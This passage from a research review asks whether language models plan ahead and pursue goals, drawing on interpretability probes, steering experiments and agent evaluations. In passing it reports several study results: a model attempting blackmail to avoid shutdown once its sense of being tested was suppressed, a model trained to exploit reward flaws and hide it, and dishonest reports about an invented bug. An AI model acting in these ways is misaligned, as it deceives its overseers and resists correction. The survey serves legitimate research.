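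In a smaller experiment, Maar and colleagues tried to change the rhyming word while keeping the same rhyme sound. They took first lines that strongly suggested "night" and others that suggested "light", and steered between the two at the line break. With a new first line ending in "tight", this changed the probability of a word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. Steering between rhyme families had a stronger effect. They suggest that planning a particular rhyming word may require larger models, but they tested only one prompt and measured only the last word.

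### Planning and improvising in small models

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, which produced "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They checked every step of the line and found no feature that met their standard for planning. At the end of the line, features for the sounds in "grab it" combined with features for compulsion, which respond to phrases such as "had to", to produce "habit". Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find roughly this mechanism in Haiku.

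The same small model did plan in some of the programming tasks described earlier. One task was to calculate a tetrahedral number, for which the formula is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. Just before the model opened the first bracket, some features already pointed to the "2" in the formula. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead wrote a function that called itself and gave wrong answers.

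They found no clear rule for when the model plans. It sometimes switched between planning and improvising on similar tasks, or even from one token to the next. The difference from poetry may be that an opening bracket commits the program to a particular approach, whereas the first words of a line leave many rhymes available, so planning the rhyme that early would help less.

The base version of Gemma 2 2B solved all 11 tasks on which the tuned model improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned model planned. In the tetrahedral task, the base model had features for the correct "2" and also for a minus sign from a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus sign features made it write the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves the choice between plans but doesn't create the ability to plan. However, they had selected only tasks that the tuned model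 could solve, so the comparison was bound to favour that model.

Other experiments on small models show how easily a result can look like planning. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, tried to reproduce Haiku's sensitivity to a single position in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one poem, a feature for "around" raised the probability of that word from about one in twenty million to 46%, but only when injected at one token. This resembled Haiku's pattern, except that the token came immediately before the rhyming word. An intervention there can change the next word directly, without any plan, and the paper now includes a correction that makes this distinction.

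In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) then tested the line break in four small models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. In one set of 720 samples, injecting a word's feature there made that word the first of the new line 703 times, but the rhyme six words later did not change. The features had been chosen for the words they directly made more likely, so they may have been the wrong ones for detecting a plan. To avoid this problem, Jacopin replaced the whole activation at the line break, in every layer, with one from a poem with a different rhyme. This produced the new rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

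### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a plan. Hanna and Ameisen, Maar and colleagues, and Ma and Rui all find that changing activations at the end of the first line can change the rhyme in the larger Qwen-3 models. Maar and colleagues treat this as evidence of planning, while Hanna and Ameisen treat it as evidence of only the forward half of planning. Ma and Rui describe the same kind of dependence as reliance on the last word of the first line.

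Their description seems the most accurate for this result. The first line requires a certain sound, and a model can track this sound without having chosen a word that fits it. In Haiku, the researchers could distinguish tracking the sound from choosing a word, because the sound features at "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The evidence that open models also choose a word ahead of time is much weaker.

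Some negative results could be due to the tools. Hanna and Ameisen say that their automatic rule for finding sound features missed a fair number, and they set the steering strengths by hand. The transcoders in Jacopin's study were far smaller than Anthropic's, and Lindsey and colleagues did not report how strongly they had steered Haiku. But replacing a whole activation doesn't depend on finding the right features, and it had almost no effect at the line break in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. So poor tools probably don't explain why these models differ from Gemma-3-27B.

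Model size doesn't explain the difference either, although larger models rhyme better. Gemma 2 9B can be steered at the line break, while the larger Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B show almost no effect there. Model family seems to matter, but nobody has established why. Tokenization can't be the whole explanation. Gemma uses separate tokens for a comma and a line break, whereas Qwen and Llama combine them into one, but Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B split the text in the same way and still differ.

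### What a decisive test would look like

A better test would keep the rhyme sound fixed and change only the word. Researchers could collect first lines that share a rhyme sound, some of which usually lead to "night" and others to "light". They would copy the activation at the line break from a "light" line into a "night" line, then let the model write the whole second line. If "light" became more common, a change of rhyme sound could not explain it. Suppressing "rabbit" in Haiku came close to this test, but the published example is a single couplet.

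The researchers would also have to check the words before the rhyme. They could remove the first line and the last word, as Maar and colleagues did, and have a different model complete what was left. If that model chose "light" more often for the altered lines than for the unaltered ones, the earlier words would have been leading to "light". Removing more words from the end, one at a time, would show how early in the line this started. They could repeat the test with activations from lines on the same subject that usually lead to another rhyming word, to rule out an effect of subject matter.

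Researchers would also need to remove the information at the line break without replacing it. Ma and Rui point out that a representation might influence the output only when researchers insert it artificially. If the model led up to its rhymes just as well after the removal, it would not have been relying on that information. Running these tests on hundreds of couplets, with base and post-trained versions of the same models, would show how common such planning is and whether next-token training is enough to produce it.

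Even a positive result would not mean that the model had picked one word before starting the line. Haiku had features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break. When a model samples its words at random, a word drawn partway through the line could still determine which of the two ends it.

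## How far ahead do a model's internal representations reach?

Planning a rhyme means choosing one word about eight tokens ahead, but much of what people call planning reaches further. A writer may know how a letter will end before starting it, and a programmer may know which part of a program has to change long before changing it. Researchers have looked for similar foresight in language models, over whole answers and over tasks that take dozens of steps. Most of them used probes, so they have shown much more about what information can be read from a model than about what the model uses.

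### Exact words in ordinary text

To check whether couplets were a special case, Ma and Rui took 1,200 passages from The Pile, a large public collection of text, and had three models continue them. They trained linear probes to predict the token each model would write at various distances ahead. A probe counted as correct if that token was among its five best guesses. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens, the probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies, in any layer of any model.

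The models always took the most likely token, so the text so far already determined the eighth token. The result means only that a simple probe can't read that token from the activations. Because the result is an average over ordinary text, it could also hide a few places where the models do look ahead.

Requiring exact words also makes the test demanding. A model writing our kettle letter might represent that a request for money is coming without representing whether the eighth token will be "refund", "money" or "back". The control is good evidence that models don't plan ordinary prose word by word, but it is little evidence about whether they represent the gist.

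### Properties of a whole answer

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, looked for broader properties. They recorded activations at the end of a prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained small neural networks to predict six things about the coming answer:

- its length
- the number of steps in a maths solution
- the animal in a story
- the option the model would pick after explaining its reasoning
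- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether its verdict on a factual claim would match the truth

The experiments covered four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each in a base and a tuned version. The predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the real ones in the tuned models and less strongly in the base models. For the other four properties, the probes beat random guessing in both versions, so models can have this kind of information without post-training. Within each family of tuned models, the probes worked better on larger models.

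When the researchers prompted the models to estimate the length of an answer before writing it, the models could not reproduce what the probes found. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the real length, and most tuned models did only slightly better.

Dong and colleagues conclude that a model plans part of its answer as soon as it has read the prompt. But several of these properties depend heavily on the question. "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" needs a longer answer than a request for a date, and a model is more likely to get an obscure medical question wrong. A probe could therefore predict length and correctness better than random guessing from the kind of question alone, even if the model had planned nothing. A stronger test would check whether another model's activations on the same prompts predict the first model's answers equally well.

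The researchers also applied their probes partway through answers. Accuracy started high, dipped in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that the model begins with an overall plan, then writes more locally, and finally returns to a clearer plan. But they had trained these probes on activations from the end of the prompt, so the dip could instead mean that the model stores the information differently in the middle of an answer, or attends back to the prompt when it needs it.

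Hanna and Ameisen object that planning means working out the steps towards a goal, whereas these probes find at most the goal. Their test with story animals, described earlier, suggests that the models hardly used what the probes could read. The test included Llama-3 8B, which Dong and colleagues had also studied. The probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 in nearly every layer of that model, where 1 would be perfect. Replacing the model's activations had more effect than in the Qwen-3 models, but the model still rarely switched to the other prompt's animal. Dong and colleagues name the causal role of these representations as a main open question.

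### The outcome of a long programming task

A coding agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it read files, edit code and run tests. It works in steps, and the result of each step is added to the text it reads for the next. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) ran two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, on 1,231 programming tasks, producing 22,714 runs with a median length of 52 steps. They tested the code after every edit, then trained linear probes on the model's activations to predict the state of the code at the current step and up to 50 steps later.

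Accuracy here is the AUC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a moment when the code to be predicted passes all its tests than to a moment when it fails. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the current code, the best probe reached 0.83 on Qwen and 0.73 on Laguna. The table shows approximate results for Laguna at longer distances, on the two benchmarks that supplied the tasks.

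| Steps ahead | SWE-Bench-Verified | SWE-Bench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Silva and colleagues describe this as a "latent programming horizon" of roughly 25 steps. But at that distance, the probe ranks only 55% of pairs correctly on the first benchmark.

Even the better scores need not come from a plan. The probe has to predict the result of the most recent edit at the later step, and edits are rare. Laguna made about three edits per run on the first benchmark and five on the second. Over short distances the code often has not changed, so the probe can succeed by reading the state of the current code.

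Over longer distances, the probe may be detecting how difficult the task is. An agent working on an easy task is more likely to have correct code 50 steps later, whatever it has planned. This would explain why accuracy on the second benchmark levels off at about 0.60 instead of falling to chance. Silva and colleagues cite earlier work in which a probe predicted from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly.

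The controls don't rule out the possibility that the probes only detect how difficult a task is. Probes trained on randomly shuffled results scored 0.50, which shows that the activations contain a real signal, but shuffling also breaks the link between results and difficulty. The researchers also tested the probes on tasks that weren't in the training set. This rules out memorisation of particular tasks as the explanation, but the probes could still have learned what hard tasks look like.

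The agent made up to ten attempts at each task, so successful and failed attempts at the same task could be compared, with difficulty held constant. If a probe could still predict early on which attempts would succeed, it would be detecting something about the attempt itself. But that might only be a plan the agent had already written out in its reasoning, or the fact that it had found the right file.

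Passing the tests is also an outcome, not a plan. Better evidence would be a probe that predicted which function the agent would change, and an intervention that made it change a different one. Silva and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that the agents use this information, and leave steering to later work.

### A lens for what a model might write

A probe is trained to detect whatever its designer chooses. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) start from the model's own output instead. Most of their experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5.

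Their tool, the Jacobian lens, begins with an activation in one of the model's layers. The researchers calculate how a tiny change in that activation would change the final-layer activations at the same position and at every later one. They average these effects over many positions in 1,000 passages of text, which gives one table of numbers, J, for each layer. To read a new activation h from that layer, they calculate

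token probabilities = softmax(W × norm(J × h)),

where norm rescales the numbers and W is the table that the model itself uses to turn a final activation into token scores. The result is a ranked list of words that an activation like this one tends to make the model write, either immediately or later. The averaging is there to separate this general tendency from the way the model uses the activation in one particular passage.

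In one example, the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. Neither number helps predict the rest of the word. The model was therefore representing steps of a calculation that it did not write out, although this result alone shows only that those steps were readable.

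### Changing an intermediate step

To test whether models use such steps, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens, which assigns each word a direction in the model's activations, showed "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then measured how strongly the activations pointed along the directions for "spider" and "ant". When they swapped the two values and left everything else unchanged, the model's answer went from 8 to 6.

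They repeated this with 50 questions that require an unstated intermediate fact. After the exchange, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 gave the answer that matched the new fact in 70% of cases, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so in 54%. Exchanging the intermediate facts took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the answers did, by about 17% of its depth. The model therefore seems to use the fact before it has worked out the answer. This is evidence against the concern that the "spider" direction might already partly encode the answer "8".

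Another experiment helps explain why information can be readable without having much effect. The researchers built a probe direction for each intermediate fact without using the lens, then split it into a part that the lens directions could explain and a remainder. The lens part made up only about 10% to 15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of cases. Swapping the much larger remainder changed the answer in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when the researchers also stopped the lens part from changing in response. A probe trained on whole activations could therefore succeed by reading mostly information that has little effect on the answer.

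Whether the model uses a representation also depends on the task. Given a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" both when the model had to name a famous author in that language and when it had to continue the text. Replacing the "Spanish" representation with "French" changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

These experiments show that models use unstated intermediate steps. Most of those steps lead to an answer in the next token or two, so they add more to the depth of the calculation than to how far it extends into later text.

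The researchers also removed the ten most active lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. Most next-token predictions on ordinary text stayed the same, but when the removal covered enough layers, the model could answer almost no questions that depended on an unstated intermediate fact. Its summaries, translations and sonnets also got much worse. Its performance on maths problems fell less when it wrote out its reasoning, presumably because it could read the intermediate results in its own text. An agent on a long task can also write down its plans and reread them, so its behaviour need not be short-sighted even if its internal representations reach only a short way ahead.

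Post-training seems to make some preparation start earlier. Gurnee and colleagues compared a post-trained model with its base version on a message from a user whose pain had gone after taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose. At the same point in the user's message, the lens showed "unsafe" and "dangerous" in the post-trained model, but "pain" and "now" in the base model. The base model gave similar replies in such tests, but tended not to represent these reactions until the reply began. A base model also has to predict the user's next words, whereas post-training rewards only the reply.

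The lens can show only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its lists are often meaningless in the first third of the layers. The lists also do not show how the words relate, so "refund" could be something the model is about to request, something the shop has refused, or just the topic. A model can also have information that the lens does not show. When Sonnet continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, but the lens showed no character counts. Swapping the directions that correspond to numbers did not move the line breaks either.

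### Does a distant aim govern nearer choices?

Someone who wants a working kettle may decide to ask for an exchange, then to mention the receipt, and only then choose the words. To show that a model has this kind of hierarchy, researchers would have to change its representation of the distant aim and find that several nearer choices changed to suit the new aim. None of these experiments has done that, though some come close in certain respects.

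In one couplet from Gurnee and colleagues, Sonnet followed "The soldier marched into the night" with "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light" in the model's internal representations, the line ended in "morning light". The two words rhyme, so the swap changed the specific word while keeping the rhyme sound, and the word before it changed to fit. But the published change reaches back only that one word, and the researchers made the swap at every position, so the result doesn't show how early the model needed the rhyming word.

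Another experiment examined a more abstract representation, that of a strategy. The model read a series of choices between A and B, was told that the last outcome had made it "happy" or "sad", and had to decide whether to repeat or switch its choice. The lens showed words for the appropriate strategy, and swapping the representations of the two strategies reversed the choice. The represented strategy therefore controlled what the model did, but this was only to write a single letter immediately afterwards, and the prompt had named both strategies.

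Other interventions affected whole responses. In a fictional test, Sonnet works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 13 of 180 after the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". Its representation of the scenario as a test, which is a judgement about the situation rather than an aim, had therefore affected a choice much later in the text.

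One training experiment found something closer to an aim. The researchers interrupted Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on the text of reflections based on ethical principles. Later, without asking it to reflect, they asked for progress reports on tasks in which an agent had invented a software bug. The model's average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means presenting the bug as real. The lens now showed words such as "ethical" and "honestly" before the report began. Removing 176 directions of this kind raised the score back to 0.22, but had no effect on the original model. A general standard, represented in advance, therefore shaped the whole report. However, the model could apply that standard to each sentence as it wrote, without working back from a later result.

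The clearest sign of a lasting aim comes only from reading a model's internal representations. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens at the start of the model's answers, even to unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared in a version without this training. Gurnee and colleagues did not report removing these two words from the model's representations to see whether it stopped exploiting the flaws.

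Hanna and Ameisen expect models to develop separate planning mechanisms for the cases that matter most to the training loss, so a mechanism for nouns or rhymes would not automatically extend to distant aims. To look for a hidden goal, they suggest starting from a broad action, such as a refusal or a particular suggestion, and tracing which earlier representations caused it. In the kettle letter, the action might be mentioning the receipt. If the trace led back to a representation of an exchange, researchers could replace it with a representation of a repair before the model began the letter. A model with a hierarchy of aims should then change both what it asks for and which details it gives the shop.

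## Do language-model agents act as if they have a goal?

We can't tell how goal-directed an agent is from whether it succeeds at a task. Suppose an agent writes to a shop to get a faulty kettle replaced. If it gets a working one, it may only have been imitating persistent customers. If it doesn't, it may still have been pursuing a replacement but lacked some ability, such as finding the order number.

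Psychologists distinguish goals from habits by taking away the value of the outcome, a procedure called outcome devaluation. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes using it on AI agents. Once a rat has learned to press a lever for food, the experimenters make the food worthless to it. The rat stops pressing if it was doing so to get the food, but carries on if it was acting out of habit. We could test the kettle agent in the same way by telling it, halfway through the correspondence, that a friend has given the customer a new kettle. An agent that kept demanding an exchange would be acting out of habit. But an agent can pass such a simple test in many different ways, so passing reveals little about how it chooses its actions.

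### Comparing performance with ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate goals from ability. They define goal-directedness as how far a model uses the abilities it has to achieve the goal it was given:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

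A score of 1 means the model used its abilities fully, and 0 means it did no better than choosing at random. A weak model can therefore score 1 if it fully uses the abilities it has.

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model could measure each one any number of times. Each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, a single measurement would typically be off by about 0.8 cm, and the average of 16 measurements by about 0.2 cm.

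The researchers also tested how well each model could measure by asking it only to measure the height of a single block. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured that well every time and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. With three blocks, random choices give an average tower of 15 cm and perfect choices give 16.25 cm. Suppose a model's simulated towers average 16.1 cm, but its real towers average 15.8 cm. Its score is then (15.8 − 15)/(16.1 − 15), or about 0.73.

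Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, on this task and three others. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got 11.32 cm for one of them, although no block was taller than 10 cm. It wrote that it should probably measure the blocks again, but started building without doing so.

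The scores differed from success rates. No model did perfectly when it had to plan and build two towers of similar height, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very high because they built about as well as they did when building was the whole task. GPT-4o built no better than the other models in the larger task, and it scored lower because it built almost perfectly when that was all it had to do. On the tallest-tower task, telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

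A low score could also mean that the model was pursuing something else. For example, developers may train models to keep their answers short, and a model that measures each block only once may be doing what that training rewarded. Many measurements don't necessarily show diligence either, because some of the weaker models kept repeating a measurement after getting stuck in a loop. The models tested are also old by now, and the researchers left out models that reason at length before answering, because those models often made up the environment's replies.

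### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, calculate how well a utility function, which gives each outcome a score, predicts a system's behaviour. This approach doesn't require measuring ability. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does.

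In one example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Getting the cheese has a utility of +1, and missing it has a utility of −1. A softmax turns these utilities into predicted probabilities for the two moves, and an adjustable number sets how reliably the mouse is predicted to go for the cheese.

If the real mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best setting gives that move a probability of 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. If we assumed no goal, we would give each move a probability of 0.5, and the average would be ln 0.5, or −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and so would one that always ran away, because the position of the cheese predicts both behaviours equally well. A mouse that moved at random would score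 0.

MacDermott and colleagues' score reflects an agent's skill as well as its goals. A mouse with a poor sense of smell might go the right way only 80% of the time, even when trying as hard as it could. Everitt and colleagues' measure would give that mouse a score of 1 if a separate test of its sense of smell showed the same limit. MacDermott and colleagues' score also depends on how easy the goal is to reach. In a small grid world, a perfect agent's score fell as the target area grew, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it.

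For a language model, the score depends heavily on which outcomes we consider. A utility function can always predict a model's text perfectly if it gives high utility to whatever the model writes. The whole-text scores of Blondel and colleagues, described earlier, fit any language model in much the same way. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not be very insightful. The utility function has to be about something the text might bring about, such as a working kettle. Calculating the score also requires trying other behaviour in the same environment, which would be difficult in a real correspondence with a shop. MacDermott and colleagues tested the method only in small grid worlds.

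### A language model in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied the behaviour and internal states of one agent. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It received a maze drawn in text, with "A" for its position, "G" for the goal and "#" for walls. Its instructions were to reach G in as few steps as possible, and it chose one move at a time. It could always see the whole maze, so it didn't have to explore or remember anything.

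On the smallest grids, 7 squares wide, 97% of the agent's moves followed a shortest path, compared with 79% on the largest, 15 squares wide. All of its moves did so on grids without obstacles, compared with 67% in the densest mazes. These declines probably reflect the limits of the agent's ability, since the goal was the same throughout.

To see whether the model relied on a maze's layout, the researchers mirrored the mazes, rotated them by 90 degrees, swapped their rows and columns, or exchanged the start and the goal. None of these changes makes a maze harder, and none made a statistically significant difference to the results. This is some evidence against a habit such as moving right when uncertain. But the test compares overall results on the original and altered mazes. If the goals already lay in all directions in the original mazes, moving right would help and hurt equally often in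 both sets, and the test would not detect the habit.

In another set of mazes, a locked door blocked the way, and the model had to fetch a key first. It reached the goal in 100% of runs, and nearly 99% of its moves were optimal. It had to move away from the goal to get the key, so it wasn't just moving closer to the goal at every step. However, the prompt had told it to fetch the key if a door was in the way, so it didn't have to work out this step itself.

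The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17%. Only about 3% of its moves were not optimal, and 75% of those went towards the key. Some moves would approach the key by chance, but the researchers give no comparable figure for these mazes without a key.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned in training that keys usually matter in games. The prompt may also have contributed, because it still explained at length how keys and doors work. Either way, the result resembles a habit that survives devaluation. The model sometimes goes for a key that no longer leads to anything, as one might expect if it chose moves partly by what players usually do when there is a key.

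In a third kind of maze, two routes to the goal were equally short, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. Taking that route added no steps, so the choice is consistent with pursuing the goal. But the model reached the goal in only 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in the same mazes without a key.

### Looking for the map and the route

An agent may choose a wrong move because it has misread the maze. To investigate this, Arghal and colleagues trained probes on the model's activations from just before and just after its written reasoning. One probe used an activation and a square's coordinates to predict what the square contained. A small neural network version did this fairly well, but a linear version got only 39% of squares right on grids 11 squares wide.

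The recovered maps often marked several squares around the true position as the agent or the goal, and they showed the walls poorly. Still, the best guess at either position was less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids.

Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once, so that none of its predictions could be based on an earlier one.

| What the probes recovered | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
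|---|---|---|
| Contents of a square | 75% correct | 60% correct |
| Distance to the goal | Off by 3.2 steps on average | Off by 2.7 steps on average |
| Next move | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |
| All of the first five moves | 7.3% correct | Lower |

As the model wrote out its reasoning, the maze and the longer route became harder to read from these activations, while the next move became easier to read. The improvement for the next move is unsurprising, because the model had usually settled on a move in its text by the end. The evidence for a longer plan is weak. Random guessing would get five moves right only 0.1% of the time, but a probe could beat that by using the goal's rough location and the model's frequent tendency to keep going in the same direction.

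The researchers also checked the model's moves against the maps the probe recovered. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the recovered map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Behaviour alone could not have suggested this. But a map with the goal in the wrong place will also make some wrong moves look right by chance. To interpret the 58%, we would need to know how often a randomly blurred map does the same. Overall, the model's moves fit the real maze slightly better than the recovered map.

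Activation patching did not show that the model used the map. The researchers moved the agent or the goal, then copied activations between the two versions of the maze. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, even at the positions where the probes had worked. Copying all layers did change it, but only at the tokens that described the maze or at the token just before the answer. Copying at the maze tokens is much like showing the model a different maze, and copying at the token before the answer may replace a decision the model has already made.

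### Can behaviour reveal which goal an agent has?

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that observers often can't predict from an agent's behaviour what it will do in new conditions, even if it pursues a known goal perfectly.

In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments whose effects it has learned exactly. The first helps 40% of patients and the second 60%, so the AI chooses the second. Suppose it then has to treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. The AI might have learned a model of the disease in which the first treatment helps 20% of these patients and the second 80%. It might instead have learned a model that fits the earlier data equally well, but in which the first treatment helps 80% and the second 40%. An observer who has seen only the earlier patients can't tell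 which model the AI uses, or which treatment it will choose.

Bellot and colleagues show that if an AI knows conditions have changed but not how, observers can't rule out any choice it might make. Prediction is even harder if the AI pursues a proxy, such as a test result that usually goes along with good health. But under some known changes, past behaviour rules out certain choices, and watching the AI in more environments narrows the possibilities further.

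In the ordinary mazes, the letter G always marked the goal, so an agent that went to G because the prompt called it the goal would behave exactly like one that went there out of habit. The researchers could tell the two apart by marking the goal with a different letter and leaving G in the maze as a decoy.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The problem is harder when an agent can affect an outcome only through an intermediate step. MacDermott and colleagues prove that such an agent will seem at least as goal-directed towards the step as towards the outcome. For example, if an agent writing to a shop can get a kettle only by changing the shop's reply, it will seem at least as interested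 in the reply as in the kettle.

Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that other agents complicate the calculation. When two mice compete for the same cheese, one might move away from it as a bluff. To predict what a goal-directed mouse would do, we have to model what each mouse expects of the other, and this quickly becomes too much to compute. The kettle agent presents a similar problem, because the shop responds to what the agent writes.

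These are good objections to any single score meant to show what an agent wants, but they matter less when we compare two specific goals. To find out whether the agent is after a refund or a working kettle, we can have the shop let it choose between them. If it consistently chooses the kettle, even when the refund is easier to get, that is evidence that it prefers the kettle to the refund, though we still don't know whether any kettle would do.

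### Do probes solve the problem?

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system helps identify its goals. Two systems might pursue the same goal through very different internal processes, and a goal may also depend on things outside the system. A mouse that has learned to look for something yellow can find cheese without representing cheese.

They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and trained probes to identify each network's task from its weights. The probes did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against the maze study, because separately trained networks can arrange the same solution differently in their weights, whereas Arghal and colleagues compared the activations of a single network.

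A bigger problem for the maze study is that the position of G was already in the prompt. Recovering it from the activations shows that the model has read the maze, just as finding the rhyme sound at the end of a first line shows that it has read the line. A better test would be to tell the model to avoid G and go to another letter. If the probe still gave the position of G, it would be detecting the letter rather than the goal. If it gave the position of the new target, it would be detecting something closer to an aim, and researchers could then use patching to test whether the model's moves depended on it.

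### Stronger models and competing goals

In all these tests of language models, the prompt supplied the goal, which leaves open whether the goal is in any sense the model's own. Researchers can still test how firmly a model keeps to it. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had several models released in 2025 manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions, set the goal of maximising profit, while stakeholders sent messages urging the models to invest in low-emission companies. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B all kept to the profit goal almost perfectly for 30 steps. The older GPT-4o-mini drifted from it.

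In a further test, the newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. The instructions still said to maximise profit, but the agent had been doing something else in the text so far. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Versions that reasoned before acting generally did better, but only GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a similar experiment on ranking hospital patients, most of the models returned to the assigned goal.

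Another experiment came close to an outcome devaluation test. After a model had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote its system prompt to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning usually kept pursuing profit, while Sonnet with reasoning usually switched.

We would expect a model that scores actions by how well they fit the text so far to continue the drift. The models that recovered gave more weight to the stated goal than to the pattern in the transcript, although that goal was also part of the text. Some of the drift may have been due to misunderstanding. In a related test, models put new money into the right companies but failed to sell the shares they already held. GPT-5-mini also drifted when the prompt was less explicit about old shares.

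Even with strong models, it can be hard to tell poor ability from weak goal-directedness. Arghal and colleagues tried mazes in which the agent could see only the squares near places it had already been. GPT-5.1, like GPT-OSS-20B, retraced its steps unnecessarily and went towards dead ends it had already seen. The researchers left these mazes out of the main study because they couldn't tell which of the two explained the behavior.

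*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, tested whether models break rules for strategic reasons. It collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces. In one workplace, an assistant could hide a message that recommended shutting it down. The study independently varied six factors that should matter to a strategic agent, such as whether breaking the rule would achieve anything, and six that should matter less, such as the date.

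The two groups of factors explained the models' behaviour about equally well, and the strategic factors didn't become more important in more capable models. A goal stated in the prompt had one of the largest effects. Whether the action would work, which should matter most to an agent pursuing an outcome, was not among the four most influential factors. More capable models seemed to react more strongly to a conflict between their goal and what people wanted, but this varied a lot between models. The researchers had to adjust the scenarios to get the models to break the rules at all, so the results may not carry over to ordinary use.

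When nobody assigns a goal, models behave differently from people. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared 175 people with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two other models in a game where the player repeatedly chooses one of six potions and tries to find its recipe. People gradually explored the potions and learned to make them, each in their own way. Most of the models either found one recipe that worked and kept using it, or did surprisingly badly, and separate runs of the same model were much alike. A player trying to succeed as often as possible would stick to one recipe, so the models that did this may have been pursuing that goal, which few people chose.

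## Do a model's stated preferences guide what it does?

A model without an assigned goal might still prefer some outcomes to others. If it had a stable ranking of outcomes and chose words partly by which outcome they would lead to, the ranking would add a second level of evaluation above how well each word fits the text. But a model could also answer that saving a life is better than receiving a kayak whenever someone asks, and never use that judgement for anything else.

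### Fitting utilities to choices

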